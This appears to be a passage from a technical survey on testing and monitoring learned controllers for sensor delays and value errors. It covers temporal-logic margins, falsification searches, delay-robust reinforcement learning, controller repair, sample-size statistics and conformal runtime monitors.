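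Mixed units are easy to overlook because the program still returns a number. If the jet's horizontal position is in metres and its altitude in feet, an error of 100 means 100 metres sideways but only about 30 metres up or down, and the computed distance to the no-fly zone is meaningless. Downsampling also changes the unit of time, so if the assessor kept every fifth step, a tolerance of 2 samples means 10 original steps.

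### Software

Most monitoring software computes value margins. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) calls the minimum and maximum rules for value margins the most common choice in testing and monitoring. The library in *RTAMT* (2025) uses these rules. The paper names S-TaLiRo and Breach as earlier tools for computing margins and discusses time margins only as related work. Newer work has concentrated on speed, and *ScanSTL* (2026), for example, evaluates margins in parallel.

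*Reelay* (2026) presents a monitor for formulas that refer only to past readings. To check a deadline with it, an assessor has to rewrite "over the pad within the next 10 steps" as "over the pad at some point in the last 10 steps" and evaluate the new formula at the deadline. In one of the paper's tests, the monitor took 454 nanoseconds per reading, or 2,738 through its Python interface, compared with 20,590 for RTAMT. With longer time bounds in the same test, RTAMT took 31,536 nanoseconds, while Reelay was no slower than before.

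Fewer programs support time shifts, and most of those come from planning research. The planner in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* can maximise either a value margin or a time margin, but not both at once. Yu and colleagues have published code that finds plans that withstand separate time shifts within given limits, but it doesn't measure a value margin. Of all these programs, only Schön and Lindemann's public MATLAB code computes the joint curve.

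If all components shift together and the predicates measure distance, an ordinary value-margin tool can build the curve from shifted copies of the recording. For the F-16 recording and shifts of up to 50 steps, the curve requires 101 copies of 1,848 readings each. Processing them would take between 0.1 and 6 seconds at the speeds measured for Reelay and RTAMT.

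## Searching for the smallest error that breaks a learned controller

To find out how the F-16's controller would have flown with late or wrong readings, the assessor has to feed it such readings during a run and check whether the resulting motion meets the requirement.

### One step of delay inside the loop

Suppose a controller has to bring a quantity x to zero, such as a car's distance from the middle of its lane. At each step it takes a reading and corrects x by 0.8 times that reading:

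x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.8·x(t−d)

The reading is d steps old. The value of x is 10 up to step 0, and |x| must be at most 1 from step 5 on.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One step old | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.28 | 5.52 | 2.90 | −1.52 |
| Two steps old | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

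Without delay, x falls to 0.4 by step 2. Shifting the recording of this run 3 steps later puts the 0.4 at step 5, so the requirement still holds. Shifting it 4 steps later puts the value 2 at step 5, and the requirement fails. If only later shifts are allowed, the recording's trade-off curve is (0.997, 0), (0.984, 1), (0.92, 2), (0.6, 3), so the system appears to tolerate delays of up to 3 steps.

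The closed loop cannot tolerate even a one-step delay in its readings: x is 3.28 at step 5, and the requirement fails. At step 1, x has dropped to 2, but the controller still uses the old reading of 10, so it subtracts another 8 and overshoots to −6. The swings shrink slowly, and x is still outside the limit at step 19. With readings two steps old, the swings keep growing.

For value errors alone, the loop and the recording happen to tolerate the same amount, about 0.997. If the controller instead corrected by 1.5 times the reading, the recording would tolerate value errors of 0.69 but the loop only 0.24, because each wrong correction carries over into later steps.

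The recording can also make a controller look less tolerant of delay than it is. If the factor is 0.38, x is 1.48 at step 4 and 0.92 at step 5, so delaying the recording by one step would violate the requirement. Yet the loop meets the requirement with readings one step old, since |x| then never exceeds 0.89 from step 5 on. A trajectory's time margin is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the delay that the controller tolerates.

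This controller is a single multiplication and was not trained. It can stand in for a learned controller because the effect comes from feedback, and any controller that acts on an old reading responds late to the result of its own action. We can work out the safe delays for this controller by hand, but for a neural network the assessor usually has to run simulations and look for failures.

### Falsification

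*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates falsification, the search for a run that violates a requirement, with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spaced evenly over 50 seconds with the values in between interpolated, so the program searches over ten numbers. The car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds if it has full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, but full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which violates the requirement.

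The first input came close to a violation, with a value margin of 0.4, so similar inputs are worth trying. Falsification programs therefore search for inputs that push the margin below zero. Because the margin can change abruptly and have many local minima, most programs propose inputs, simulate them and compare the results instead of using gradient descent.

### One search inside another

In an example from the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, a controller balances a pole on a cart. It keeps the pole up when each push has a force of 10 newtons, but lets it fall at 20. An engineer would rather know whether the pole also falls at 11 newtons.

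To find the smallest deviation that causes a violation, Zhang and colleagues use a search with two layers in their 2024 paper:

1. An outer search proposes a deviation, such as a heavier cart or a stronger wind.
2. With this deviation fixed, an inner search looks for the run with the lowest margin.
3. The outer search scores the deviation by that margin and by its distance from the nominal parameters, then uses the scores to propose new deviations.

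Existing falsification programs can vary everything in one layer if the user adds the distance to the margin and minimises the sum. But minimising the sum can miss the smallest deviation that causes a violation. Suppose one deviation is at distance 0.2 with a lowest margin of −0.01, and another is at distance 0.5 with a lowest margin of −0.6. The sums are 0.19 and −0.1, so the program selects the larger deviation, although the smaller one also causes a violation.

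Both layers use CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a batch of candidates at random and then shifts the sampling distribution towards the better ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested a heuristic for the outer layer that compares the worst run under a deviation with the worst run under nominal parameters. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. In a driving task, two deviations had almost the same distance (0.190 and 0.184) and lowest margin (0.130 and 0.125), but similarities of 0.900 and 0.995. The heuristic prioritises the deviation with the lower similarity, on the theory that a controller overfitted to its training conditions is closer to failing once its behaviour starts to change.

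### Results on six benchmarks

The six test systems were the cart and pole, a lunar lander, two driving tasks, adaptive cruise control and a water tank, all with learned controllers. Each method ran three times on each system, with up to 10,000 simulations per run. The two-layer versions divided these into 100 deviations with 100 simulations each. The table gives the total number of violations found in the three runs, followed by the smallest distance at which one occurred. The distances are normalised so that parameters in different units can be combined.

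| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 90; 0.300 | 69; 0.285 | 79; 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none | 74; 0.026 | 84; 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 11; 0.143 | 22; 0.102 | 57; 0.068 |
| Car on a straight track | 25; 0.191 | 68; 0.161 | 109; 0.156 |
| Cruise control | could not run | 43; 0.110 | 110; 0.138 |
| Water tank | 300; 0.299 | 54; 0.296 | 45; 0.319 |

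The clearest result is for the lunar lander (LunarLander in the paper), where the one-layer search found no violations in 30,000 simulations, while the two-layer versions found 74 and 84. Some of these violations occurred very close to the nominal wind, turbulence and gravity. Someone using only the one-layer search could easily have concluded that the controller was safe.

The number of violations a search finds is a poor measure of how well it finds the smallest one. On the water tank, the one-layer search found 300 violations, far more than either two-layer version, but its smallest distance was no better than the plain two-layer search's 0.296. The two-layer search with the heuristic found fewer violations there than the plain version, and its smallest distance was 0.319. On cruise control, the heuristic version found more than twice as many violations as the plain one but missed the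 smallest deviation. With three runs per system, small differences in distance could be chance, so it makes sense to run both two-layer versions and keep the smallest violation from either.

### Adding sensor delays and value errors

All the deviations in these tests were system parameters that stayed fixed during a run, and none was a sensor delay. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use also allows sensor errors, though, so the same search can cover them if the simulator gives the controller the altered reading

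x̃ᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t − δᵢ) + eᵢ(t)

This applies the error formula for recordings inside the control loop. The controller acts on x̃, while the simulated machine continues from its true state x. The assessor evaluates the requirement on x because a late reading does harm here only through the actions it causes.

The outer search would choose each sensor's delay δᵢ and the limit on the value errors. The inner search would choose the starting state and the errors eᵢ(t) within that limit. Three sensors with delays of 0 to 5 steps have 6³ = 216 combinations of delays. At 100 inner simulations per combination, trying them all for a single value-error limit takes 21,600 simulations, about twice the budget in the benchmarks. If two of the sensors share a delay, the total falls to 36 combinations and 3,600 simulations.

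Combining value error and delay into a single distance would require a conversion rate between metres and steps. The assessor can avoid choosing one by keeping the two separate, as the trade-off curve does, and searching for the smallest harmful value error at each delay limit. Each violation found gives an upper bound on the controller's trade-off curve. For the loop with the factor 0.8, one step of delay causes a violation even when the values are exact. This rules out every pair with a delay, so the curve is the single point (0.997, 0).

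*Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) simulates delays that change during a run by drawing a random number from 1 to 5 at each step and giving the policy the reading from that many steps earlier. Random draws seldom produce the worst sequence of delays. An inner search could look for it, but a run of 200 steps has 5²⁰⁰ possible sequences. To reduce that number, the program could choose the delay at a few points and hold it constant in between, as the car example does with the throttle, although this would leave out rapid jitter.

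If the controller includes a learned detector, the delay should be applied to the raw sensor data, because delay can make the detector miss objects, as happened when Shahriar and colleagues delayed a lidar stream by five frames. Delaying the detector's finished list of objects would not reproduce these misses.

### Learned policies that act on old readings

Experiments confirm that short delays can greatly worsen the performance of learned policies. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) tested delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps on eight simulated control tasks. For each task, delay and training algorithm, they trained 20 policies and ran each for 20 episodes. In the tasks they plot, policies trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, performed well without delay but much worse with a delay of 4 steps.

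The policy that performed best without delay often did not perform best with delay. On a walking task without delay, SAC had an average reward of 3,582, and PPO, another common algorithm, had 1,529. López and Cruz also give each algorithm a single score for its performance over the whole range of delays. A policy scores 0 if it is no better than random and 1 if it always matches the best episode seen. PPO scored 0.102 on the walking task and SAC scored 0.013.

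A similar reversal occurs in perception. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) compares models that combine data from several vehicles in simulated fog and heavy rain. The model that was most accurate without delay kept its lead when position errors grew to 0.6 metres and angle errors to 0.6 degrees, but it was highly sensitive to late messages. Testing it only with value errors would have missed this weakness.

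How much delay a policy can tolerate also depends on the task. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that when the delay rose from 4 to 8 steps, the score of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour fell from 23.1% to 5.0% on a running task, but only from 65.3% to 52.1% on a hopping task.

These studies measure reward, so a drop in score does not show which requirement, if any, a policy would have violated. López and Cruz also trained their policies with the same delay that they tested, and delayed all readings equally. Their results show how well a policy can learn to handle a known delay. They do not show how a policy trained on punctual readings would handle late ones, which is what assessors usually worry about. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) points out that delays on real machines may also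 vary, differ between sensors and come with lost data.

### Compensating for a known delay

The standard remedy is to give the policy its recent actions along with the old reading. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that this works for a fixed delay because the last observed state and the actions taken since then contain all the available information about the present, so ordinary training methods apply again. In the example loop with readings one step old, the controller can add its latest correction to the old reading to get exactly the current x, and the run is the same as without delay.

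López and Cruz compare this remedy with a change that affects only training. Their "hindsight critics" evaluate a policy's actions using the true state, which the training program recovers from later readings. The trained policy still receives only the old reading. The scores below cover all delays from 0 to 16 steps.

| Task | SAC | SAC with recent actions | SAC with hindsight critics |
|---|---|---|---|
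| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.182 | 0.813 | 0.634 |
| Running on two legs | 0.034 | 0.187 | 0.237 |
| Walking | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.043 |

Both changes helped greatly on the first task but hardly at all on the last two, so fixes that work well on a pendulum may do little for a machine that falls over quickly.

A controller that compensates for a delay can come to depend on it. Suppose an upgrade removes the delay from the readings in the example loop, but the controller keeps adding its latest correction. Then x goes through 10, 2, 6.8, −2.5, 6.9 and −6.1, and the swings keep growing. If the readings are instead two steps old, x is −5.9 at step 5. Tests of a controller trained for a delay therefore need to include both shorter and longer delays. López and Cruz similarly expect policies that anticipate a fixed delay to be too brittle for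 delays that vary.

Testing without noise in the simulator can also make a controller look more tolerant of long delays than it is. In a simulator without randomness, a policy can in principle work out the present state exactly, so a known delay need not reduce performance once the policy has the actions it needs. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) reports that, with one delay-aware training method, performance without noise dropped at first but did not get much worse as the delay grew, while performance with noise kept declining more noticeably.

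### Retraining on failures

Once a search has found a harmful error, engineers can add it to the training runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest doing this with the violations they found. They also suggest building a monitor that warns when the system drifts towards conditions in which the controller fails.

The search can also run during training. In *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* by Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), one neural network learns to create conditions that lower the STL margin, while another learns to control the machine so that the margin rises. On a cart that had to balance a pole and follow a moving target, the attacking network controlled the target and the friction. The trained controller met both requirements from all 1,000 random starting states, while a conventional controller failed in a few cases. But the test used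 the same attacker the controller had trained against, so a different attacker might have found a failure. Bortolussi and colleagues say their method gives no worst-case guarantee.

Adding more bad data to training does not always help. When Fan and colleagues increased the late data used to train their robotaxi detector from about 1% of the original data to about 20%, the detector did worse on both late and on-time data. They recommend ignoring a sensor when its readings are very late, for example by more than 150 milliseconds.

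Another approach is to reward a large time margin directly. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a simulated warehouse robot that moves between squares of a grid. One task was to reach a storage area within a deadline and stay there for two steps. Of 1,000 test runs, 96.7% met the requirement, and 96.3% would still have met it if the trajectory had been up to two steps late. On a harder task, which was to keep visiting two loading stations, 64.8% of runs met the requirement, and 55.0% would still have met it with a shift of one step. The paper gives no results for a policy trained without the time margin, so we can't tell how much the reward contributed.

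The robot in these tests never received a late reading, because the program only shifted the recordings afterwards. In the example loop, a correction factor of 1 has the largest time margin of any factor from 0 to 1. It brings x to zero in one step, and the recording can be 4 steps late and still meet the requirement. But if the controller's readings are one step old, x swings between 10 and −10 forever. Training that included runs with this delay would favour a smaller factor, such as 0.38, which meets the requirement with and without the delay.

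### Repairing a controller without breaking what worked

Retraining changes weights that the network uses for every input, so fixing one failure can cause another. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) presents a repair method that protects situations the controller already handles. The method divides the possible starting states into small regions and sorts them into three groups: those where a verification program proves that every start succeeds, those where at least one of 100 sampled starts fails, and the rest.

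The method then repairs the failing regions one at a time, starting with those closest to success. It makes small random changes to the network's weights and favours changes that raise the average margin in the region being repaired. It occasionally accepts a slightly worse result to help it escape local optima. It rejects any change that makes a sampled starting point in a protected region fail. Repaired regions join the protected ones, and the verification program checks all regions again at the end.

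Lu and colleagues tried this on an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and on a car that had to drive out of a valley.

| | Underwater vehicle | Car in a valley |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | 2,000 | 900 |
| Failing regions before repair | 896 | 523 |
| Repaired with protection | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Repaired without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
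| Proven regions lost with protection | 0 of 141 | 0 of 366 |
| Proven regions lost without protection | 9 of 141 | 29 of 366 |

Protection had no downside for the underwater vehicle. For the car, it prevented the loss of 29 proven regions but left 66 more failing regions unrepaired. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the car starts in each region and how much the owner values a proof.

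"Repaired" means only that none of the 100 sampled starts failed. After the repair, the verification program could prove success in 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions. Another 1,661 had no known failure but no proof of success.

A later paper, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* by Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), compares the method with three other kinds of repair: further reinforcement learning guided by the requirement, imitation of correct examples, and an extra program that overrides unsafe actions as the machine runs. Only the protected method kept every proven region in both tests.

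Neither test included sensor errors, and Lu and colleagues assumed that the underwater vehicle's measurement noise was negligible. One could repair a controller's tolerance to delay by defining each region as a set of starting states together with a delay for each sensor. With two sensors and delays of 0 to 3 steps, this would multiply the number of regions by 16. The 2025 paper's worst-case estimate of computing time grows with the square of that number, so it would rise 256-fold.

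A repaired controller also needs a new search. Replaying the old failures can only show that those runs now succeed, and the changed weights may cause new failures under errors that nobody has tried.

### When a search finds nothing

A violation proves that the simulated system can fail, since anyone can replay the run and check the formula. Finding no violation is much weaker evidence that the system is robust, because the tolerance that Zhang and colleagues define requires every possible run to meet the requirement, and 10,000 simulations are only a small sample. Their one-layer search on the lunar lander shows that the failures a search misses can be close to normal conditions.

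For the same reason, the smallest violation found is only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists. The plain two-layer search alone would have put the lunar lander's limit at 0.026, but the heuristic found a violation at 0.020. Another method might find an even smaller one.

A two-layer search can miss a failure because the outer search never tries the harmful deviation, or because it does but none of the inner search's 100 simulations produces the failure. Adding outer steps doesn't solve the second problem. The assessor can check for it by repeating the inner search with more simulations at a few deviations that seemed safe, preferably those with the lowest margins.

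The assessor also cannot turn the result directly into a failure rate, because the program selects runs that look dangerous instead of sampling normal operation at random. Finding no violations in 10,000 such runs does not mean that the controller fails less than once in 10,000 normal runs, nor does finding 84 mean that it fails often in normal operation.

A search that finds no violation is more informative if other programs have also failed to find one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list competing tools that use quite different strategies, including simplified models of the system, Bayesian optimization and tree search. Their own program prompts a large language model for each new input, giving it the signal names, the resulting margin and the moment that determined the margin. It needed the fewest simulations on average for 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, and for six of them it typically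 found a violation on the first attempt. Names such as "throttle" and "speed" help the model make a good first guess, an advantage that purely numerical programs lack. This advantage may be smaller for delays, because the worst combination of sensors is harder to guess from their names.

The assessor can also test the search by planting a failure for it to find. For the example loop, a program that varies the delay from 0 to 3 steps should report a violation at a delay of one step. With a neural network, the assessor can add a rule that makes the controller brake too late under one combination of delays. If the search misses the planted failure, then finding no violation in the original controller is very weak evidence that the controller is robust.

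## Estimating risk from sampled runs

To estimate how often a controller fails, the assessor needs runs drawn at random from the conditions the machine will meet in service, not the unusual runs picked by a search for violations. The runs might differ in starting state, wind, sensor noise and delays. Each run has its own trajectory and margin, so the margin is a random variable.

### Value-at-risk of a margin

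Lindemann and colleagues describe this distribution with value-at-risk, a measure borrowed from finance. They reverse the sign of the margin to get a cost Z, so a tolerance of 3 steps becomes a cost of −3. Value-at-risk at level β is the cost that a share β of runs does not exceed:

VaR_β(Z) = the smallest α for which P(Z ≤ α) ≥ β

Suppose a run's time margin is equally likely to be any of the ten values 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1 steps, and risk is measured on the negated margin. The value-at-risk at the 90% level is then −2, which means that nine runs in ten have a margin of at least 2 steps. It would still be −2 if the worst margin were −20 instead of −1, but the conditional value-at-risk, which averages the negated margins of the worst 10% of runs, would rise from 1 to 20.

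In practice the assessor doesn't know the distribution and has to estimate it from N independent runs. Lindemann and colleagues sort the N costs from lowest to highest and calculate a correction

γ = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the accepted probability that the estimate is wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value-at-risk lies between the cost at position N(β − γ), rounded down, and the cost at position N(β + γ), rounded up. For 10,000 runs and δ = 0.01, γ is about 0.0163, so the 95% level lies between the 9,337th and the 9,663rd cost. The higher cost is the cautious choice. The bounds hold for any distribution, however skewed.

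The correction must not exceed 1 − β, or the upper position would lie beyond the last run. With δ = 0.01, the 95% level therefore needs at least 1,060 runs and the 99% level at least 26,492.

### Two plans for a T-intersection

Lindemann and colleagues use these bounds to compare two plans for three simulated cars that meet at a T-intersection. A green car, which might have a human driver, travels at 15 in both plans. In the first plan, a blue car travels at 18 and a red car at 12, so they cross in the order blue, green, red. The second plan swaps the blue and red cars' speeds, and the order becomes red, green, blue. Whenever the green car is within 10 units of the intersection, the other two must be at least 15 units away from it.

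Without any disturbance, the first plan has a spatial margin of 8.5 units and tolerates separate time shifts of 10 steps. The second has a spatial margin of 16.87 units but tolerates separate shifts of only 8 steps.

In the first test, each car started early or late by a random number of steps, with every value up to a limit equally likely. The table shows the cautious bound on the time margin that at least 95% of runs have, and the number of violations in 10,000 runs.

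| Largest start offset | First plan: margin | First plan: violations | Second plan: margin | Second plan: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 10 steps | 0 | 8 steps | 0 |
| 8 steps | 4 steps | 0 | 2 steps | 0 |
| 10 steps | 3 steps | 0 | 1 step | 78 |
| 12 steps | 1 step | 57 | 0 steps | 404 |

The first plan does better throughout. By definition, neither plan fails while the offsets stay within its own time margin.

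The second test had no start offsets but added random noise to the cars' speeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first plan had 20 violations and the second had 1. Which plan looks better depends on the chosen level. At the 85% level, the first plan tolerates 6 steps and the second 5. Both tolerate 5 steps at the 90% level, but the first tolerates 3 at 95% and 0 at 98%, while the second tolerates 4 and 2. An assessor who looked only at the 85% level would miss that the first plan, though good in most runs, has a long tail of bad ones.

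A third test combined the speed noise with fixed offsets. The red car started 5 steps early, the green car 5 steps late and the blue car 2 steps late. Violations rose to 604 for the first plan, because the red car crosses after the green one and these offsets bring them 10 steps closer together. Violations stayed at 1 for the second plan, where the red car crosses first and the offsets move the two cars 10 steps further apart.

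Relying on either margin alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice in at least one test. The time margin favours the first plan, which is the wrong choice under speed noise, and the spatial margin favours the second, which is the wrong choice under random start times. An assessor choosing between two controllers should sample the errors the machine is likely to encounter and compare the controllers at the risk level that matters for the application.

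Sampling can also show which part of a system needs better timing. Lindemann and colleagues ran a second study in which two robots, each randomly delayed, had to visit several areas by set times. When the average delay was 5 steps for the first robot and 1 step for the second, 137 of 10,000 runs failed. With the averages swapped, only 9 failed, so reducing the first robot's delays would help far more than reducing the second's.

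In both studies the delays only change when a car or robot starts, so neither tests how a learned controller reacts to late readings.

### The chance of tolerating a pair of errors

Lindemann and colleagues consider only time shifts. The extension below to pairs of value error and time shift is derived from standard statistics and is not a published result.

For a given pair, such as 2 metres and 2 steps, the assessor computes the trade-off curve of every run and counts the run as a success if the pair lies on or below its curve. The share of successes estimates the probability that a run tolerates the pair, and the correction γ applies to this share too. If 9,700 of 10,000 runs succeed, the true probability is at least 95.3% with 99% confidence. The recursive rules may give curves that are too low, which can only make the estimate more cautious.

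This estimate applies to recorded motions. To test the controller itself, the assessor adds the errors to the controller's readings during each run and counts the runs that meet the requirement. The result depends on how the simulator draws the errors. If a constant delay of 2 steps occurs in one run out of 200, the controller could fail every such run and still succeed in more than 99% of all runs.

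### Why 299 runs without a failure

Often the assessor only wants to show that the success probability exceeds some target. If a controller has a 99% chance of success in each run, the chance that it completes 299 independent runs without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. Less reliable controllers have a smaller chance. So if the assessor accepts only controllers that complete 299 runs without a failure, a controller with a reliability of 99% or less has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. This limit is what "99% reliability with 95% confidence" refers to. The phrase doesn't give the probability that a particular controller is reliable, because that also depends on how good controllers usually are.

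In general, the number of clean runs must be at least ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability).

| Reliability to show | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each additional nine costs about ten times as many runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator but seldom on a real vehicle.

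The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the margin. After sampling 299 runs, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all runs have a margin no smaller than the lowest in the sample. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 459 runs. The general formula requires 26,492 at this level because it is loose for probabilities near 0 or 1.

A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence, compared with 299 for a plan that allows none. The assessor must choose the plan before testing starts. Starting a new batch of 299 after every failure is not valid, because a controller that fails in 1% of runs passes about one batch in twenty and would eventually pass with enough attempts. The runs must also be independent, so 299 extracts from one long drive do not count as 299 runs.

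### Testing many pairs

Each additional pair adds another chance of error. If an assessor tests 20 pairs at 95% confidence each, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 64%. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the pairs, which leaves 0.25% for each and raises the number of clean runs required from 299 to 597. The increase is modest because the same runs can be used for all 20 pairs, and 100 pairs would need only 757.

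An assessor who picks the best pair to report after seeing the results has in effect tested all the candidates, and needs to correct for all of them.

The assessor can avoid the correction by using two batches of runs. They draw a candidate curve from the first batch, for instance a little below its lowest curve, and then fix it. They then do 299 new runs and check only whether each run's curve lies on or above the candidate everywhere. If all 299 do, then with 95% confidence, at least 99% of runs tolerate every pair on the candidate curve.

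### Conformal prediction

All these calculations take place before the machine goes into service. During operation, a monitor can warn that the current run may soon break the requirement. It needs a predictor, often a neural network, that forecasts the rest of the trajectory, and an estimate of how wrong the forecast might be.

Conformal prediction addresses the second question by using past errors to bound the next one. The assessor collects the prediction errors from K calibration runs that the predictor was not trained on. If the new run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors. It is therefore at most the p-th smallest calibration error with probability at least 1 − δ, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, p is 90. This guarantee holds for any predictor and any error distribution, but a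 poor predictor makes the bound wide.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply this to the margin of an STL requirement. For each calibration run, they subtract the true margin from the predicted one to measure how over-optimistic the forecast was. Suppose the predicted margin exceeds the true one by at most 4 metres in 90% of runs. If the monitor predicts that a drone will stay 6 metres clear of a no-fly zone, the true clearance will be at least 2 metres with 90% probability. If it predicts 3 metres, the bound is −1 metre, and the monitor gives a warning. The drone may still stay clear, because a negative bound means only that a violation is possible.

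The stated coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee than the confidence statements above. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 99%, the bound is the largest of the 99 errors. About 37% of calibration sets of this size give a bound that covers less than 99% of future runs. Using the largest of 299 errors would lower that figure to 5%, by the same calculation as for the 299 clean runs.

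It also matters whether the guarantee covers a whole run or a single step. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a bound that holds at all steps of a run from one that holds at a randomly chosen step. A 95% guarantee of the second kind allows the bound to fail at an average of 10 steps in a 200-step run, and all of them could fall in the dangerous part.

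Their monitor works from camera images and avoids the problem of testing many requirements at once. It estimates the margins of a fixed set of building blocks, such as "the gap was always large enough during the last 10 steps", and combines these margins by taking minimums and maximums. These operations never enlarge an error, so calibrating the building blocks once is valid for every formula that joins them with "and" and "or". On Waymo driving data, the bounds reached the guaranteed coverage.

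More cautious thresholds lead to more false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated drives to test a monitor that detects from images whether a car has reached its goal. With a conformal threshold, the monitor detected 93% of true events, up from 83%, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

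### Learned controllers under changed conditions

The main objection to all these methods is that the guarantee depends on the sampled runs resembling those in service. For conformal prediction, the condition is that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A worn sensor, heavier traffic or a longer delay breaks this condition.

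Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, measured how much this can reduce coverage. In their first simulation, a neural network steered a small F1Tenth racing car through corridors using 21 lidar rays. The monitor predicted whether the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls over the next five steps, with 90% target coverage. Plain conformal prediction achieved 92% coverage under the original conditions and 88% with five rays missing, but only 72% when noise of up to 1 metre affected the lidar.

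The second simulation used a learned race-car controller trained with one other vehicle on the track. Coverage fell from 83% under the original conditions to 64% with up to five other vehicles. The 83% was already below target. Lin and colleagues point out that successive moments in a run are not exchangeable. Chance may also have contributed, because the calibration set contained only about ten runs.

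A change in conditions does not always endanger the machine. Lin and colleagues also varied the gravity, pole length and pole mass for a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart. Many of the resulting trajectories were very different from those in training, yet the controller kept its margin. For this reason, they monitor the requirement itself instead of stopping the machine whenever its inputs look unfamiliar.

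A monitor can also correct the controller. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) describes a network trained to set the throttle of a simulated F-16, which had to hold its airspeed within a band during the final seconds of a flight. A "shield" predicts the airspeed, allows for a conformal error bound, and changes the throttle if the requirement is at risk. The hardest test combined sensor noise and delayed actions with a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, a sudden change of target speed and a narrower band. The network alone met the requirement in 60% of runs. A simpler shield that only limits how fast the throttle can change raised this to 75%, and the conformal shield raised it to 95%. However, under normal conditions the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed with the conformal shield, compared with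 2.3 seconds without a shield.

Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, so a 95% success rate means 19 successes. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least 78%. The improvement over the network alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two shields, 15 versus 19 successes, could be. The conformal guarantee does not support the 95% figure either, because Beirami and Islam calibrated the bound under normal conditions and set its coverage for a single step at 70%. The test also changed so many things at once that we cannot tell how much harm the delay did.

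### Allowing for a limited change

Distributionally robust methods assume a limit on how much the distribution can change, using a measure such as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with a probability of 94% in calibration has a probability of at least 94% − ε in service. For a target of 90% and ε = 0.04, the assessor therefore calibrates at 94%. Likewise, the 299 clean runs support a reliability of 95% instead of 99% if the distribution may shift by 0.04.

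Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated swarm of five drones. One drone had to avoid obstacles and reach a goal, and the monitor made its forecast at step 50 of 120. The reference speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. Over 50 repeats, each with 500 calibration runs and 100 test runs, the robust bound's coverage was centred above the 80% target. In a second test, which also required communication between the drones, the plain bound fell short of the target.

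The speed differed by less than 2%, yet Zhao and colleagues estimated ε at 0.172. With 500 calibration errors, the monitor must then use roughly the 487th smallest error instead of the 401st. The method works only if ε is smaller than the permitted failure probability, so it could not have given a 90% guarantee here. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from the test runs, which an assessor does not have before the machine enters service. Without such data, ε is an assumption, and they suggest treating it as a setting that controls how cautious the monitor is.

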